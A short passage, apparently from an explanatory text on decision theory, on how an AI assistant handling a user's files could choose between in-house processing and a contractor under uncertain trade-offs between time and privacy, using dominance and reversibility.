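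For the user's files, the same rule is less restrictive. Suppose the rate could be anywhere from 0.23 to 2.5 hours per privacy point. Throughout that range, using the contractor and processing the files in-house are both better than leaving them alone. Publishing them never is, so the rule excludes publishing, but it doesn't determine whether to use the contractor or process the files in-house.

The assistant could choose between in-house processing and the contractor by asking which is easier to undo. It can process the files in-house today and still send them to the contractor next week if the user decides that time matters more. Once the contractor has seen the files, nobody can undo that. This test favours in-house processing without needing an exchange rate between the values, but it gives an advantage to values whose losses are permanent. The user can't recover wasted time either, so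 the designer still has to judge which loss would be harder to make up for.
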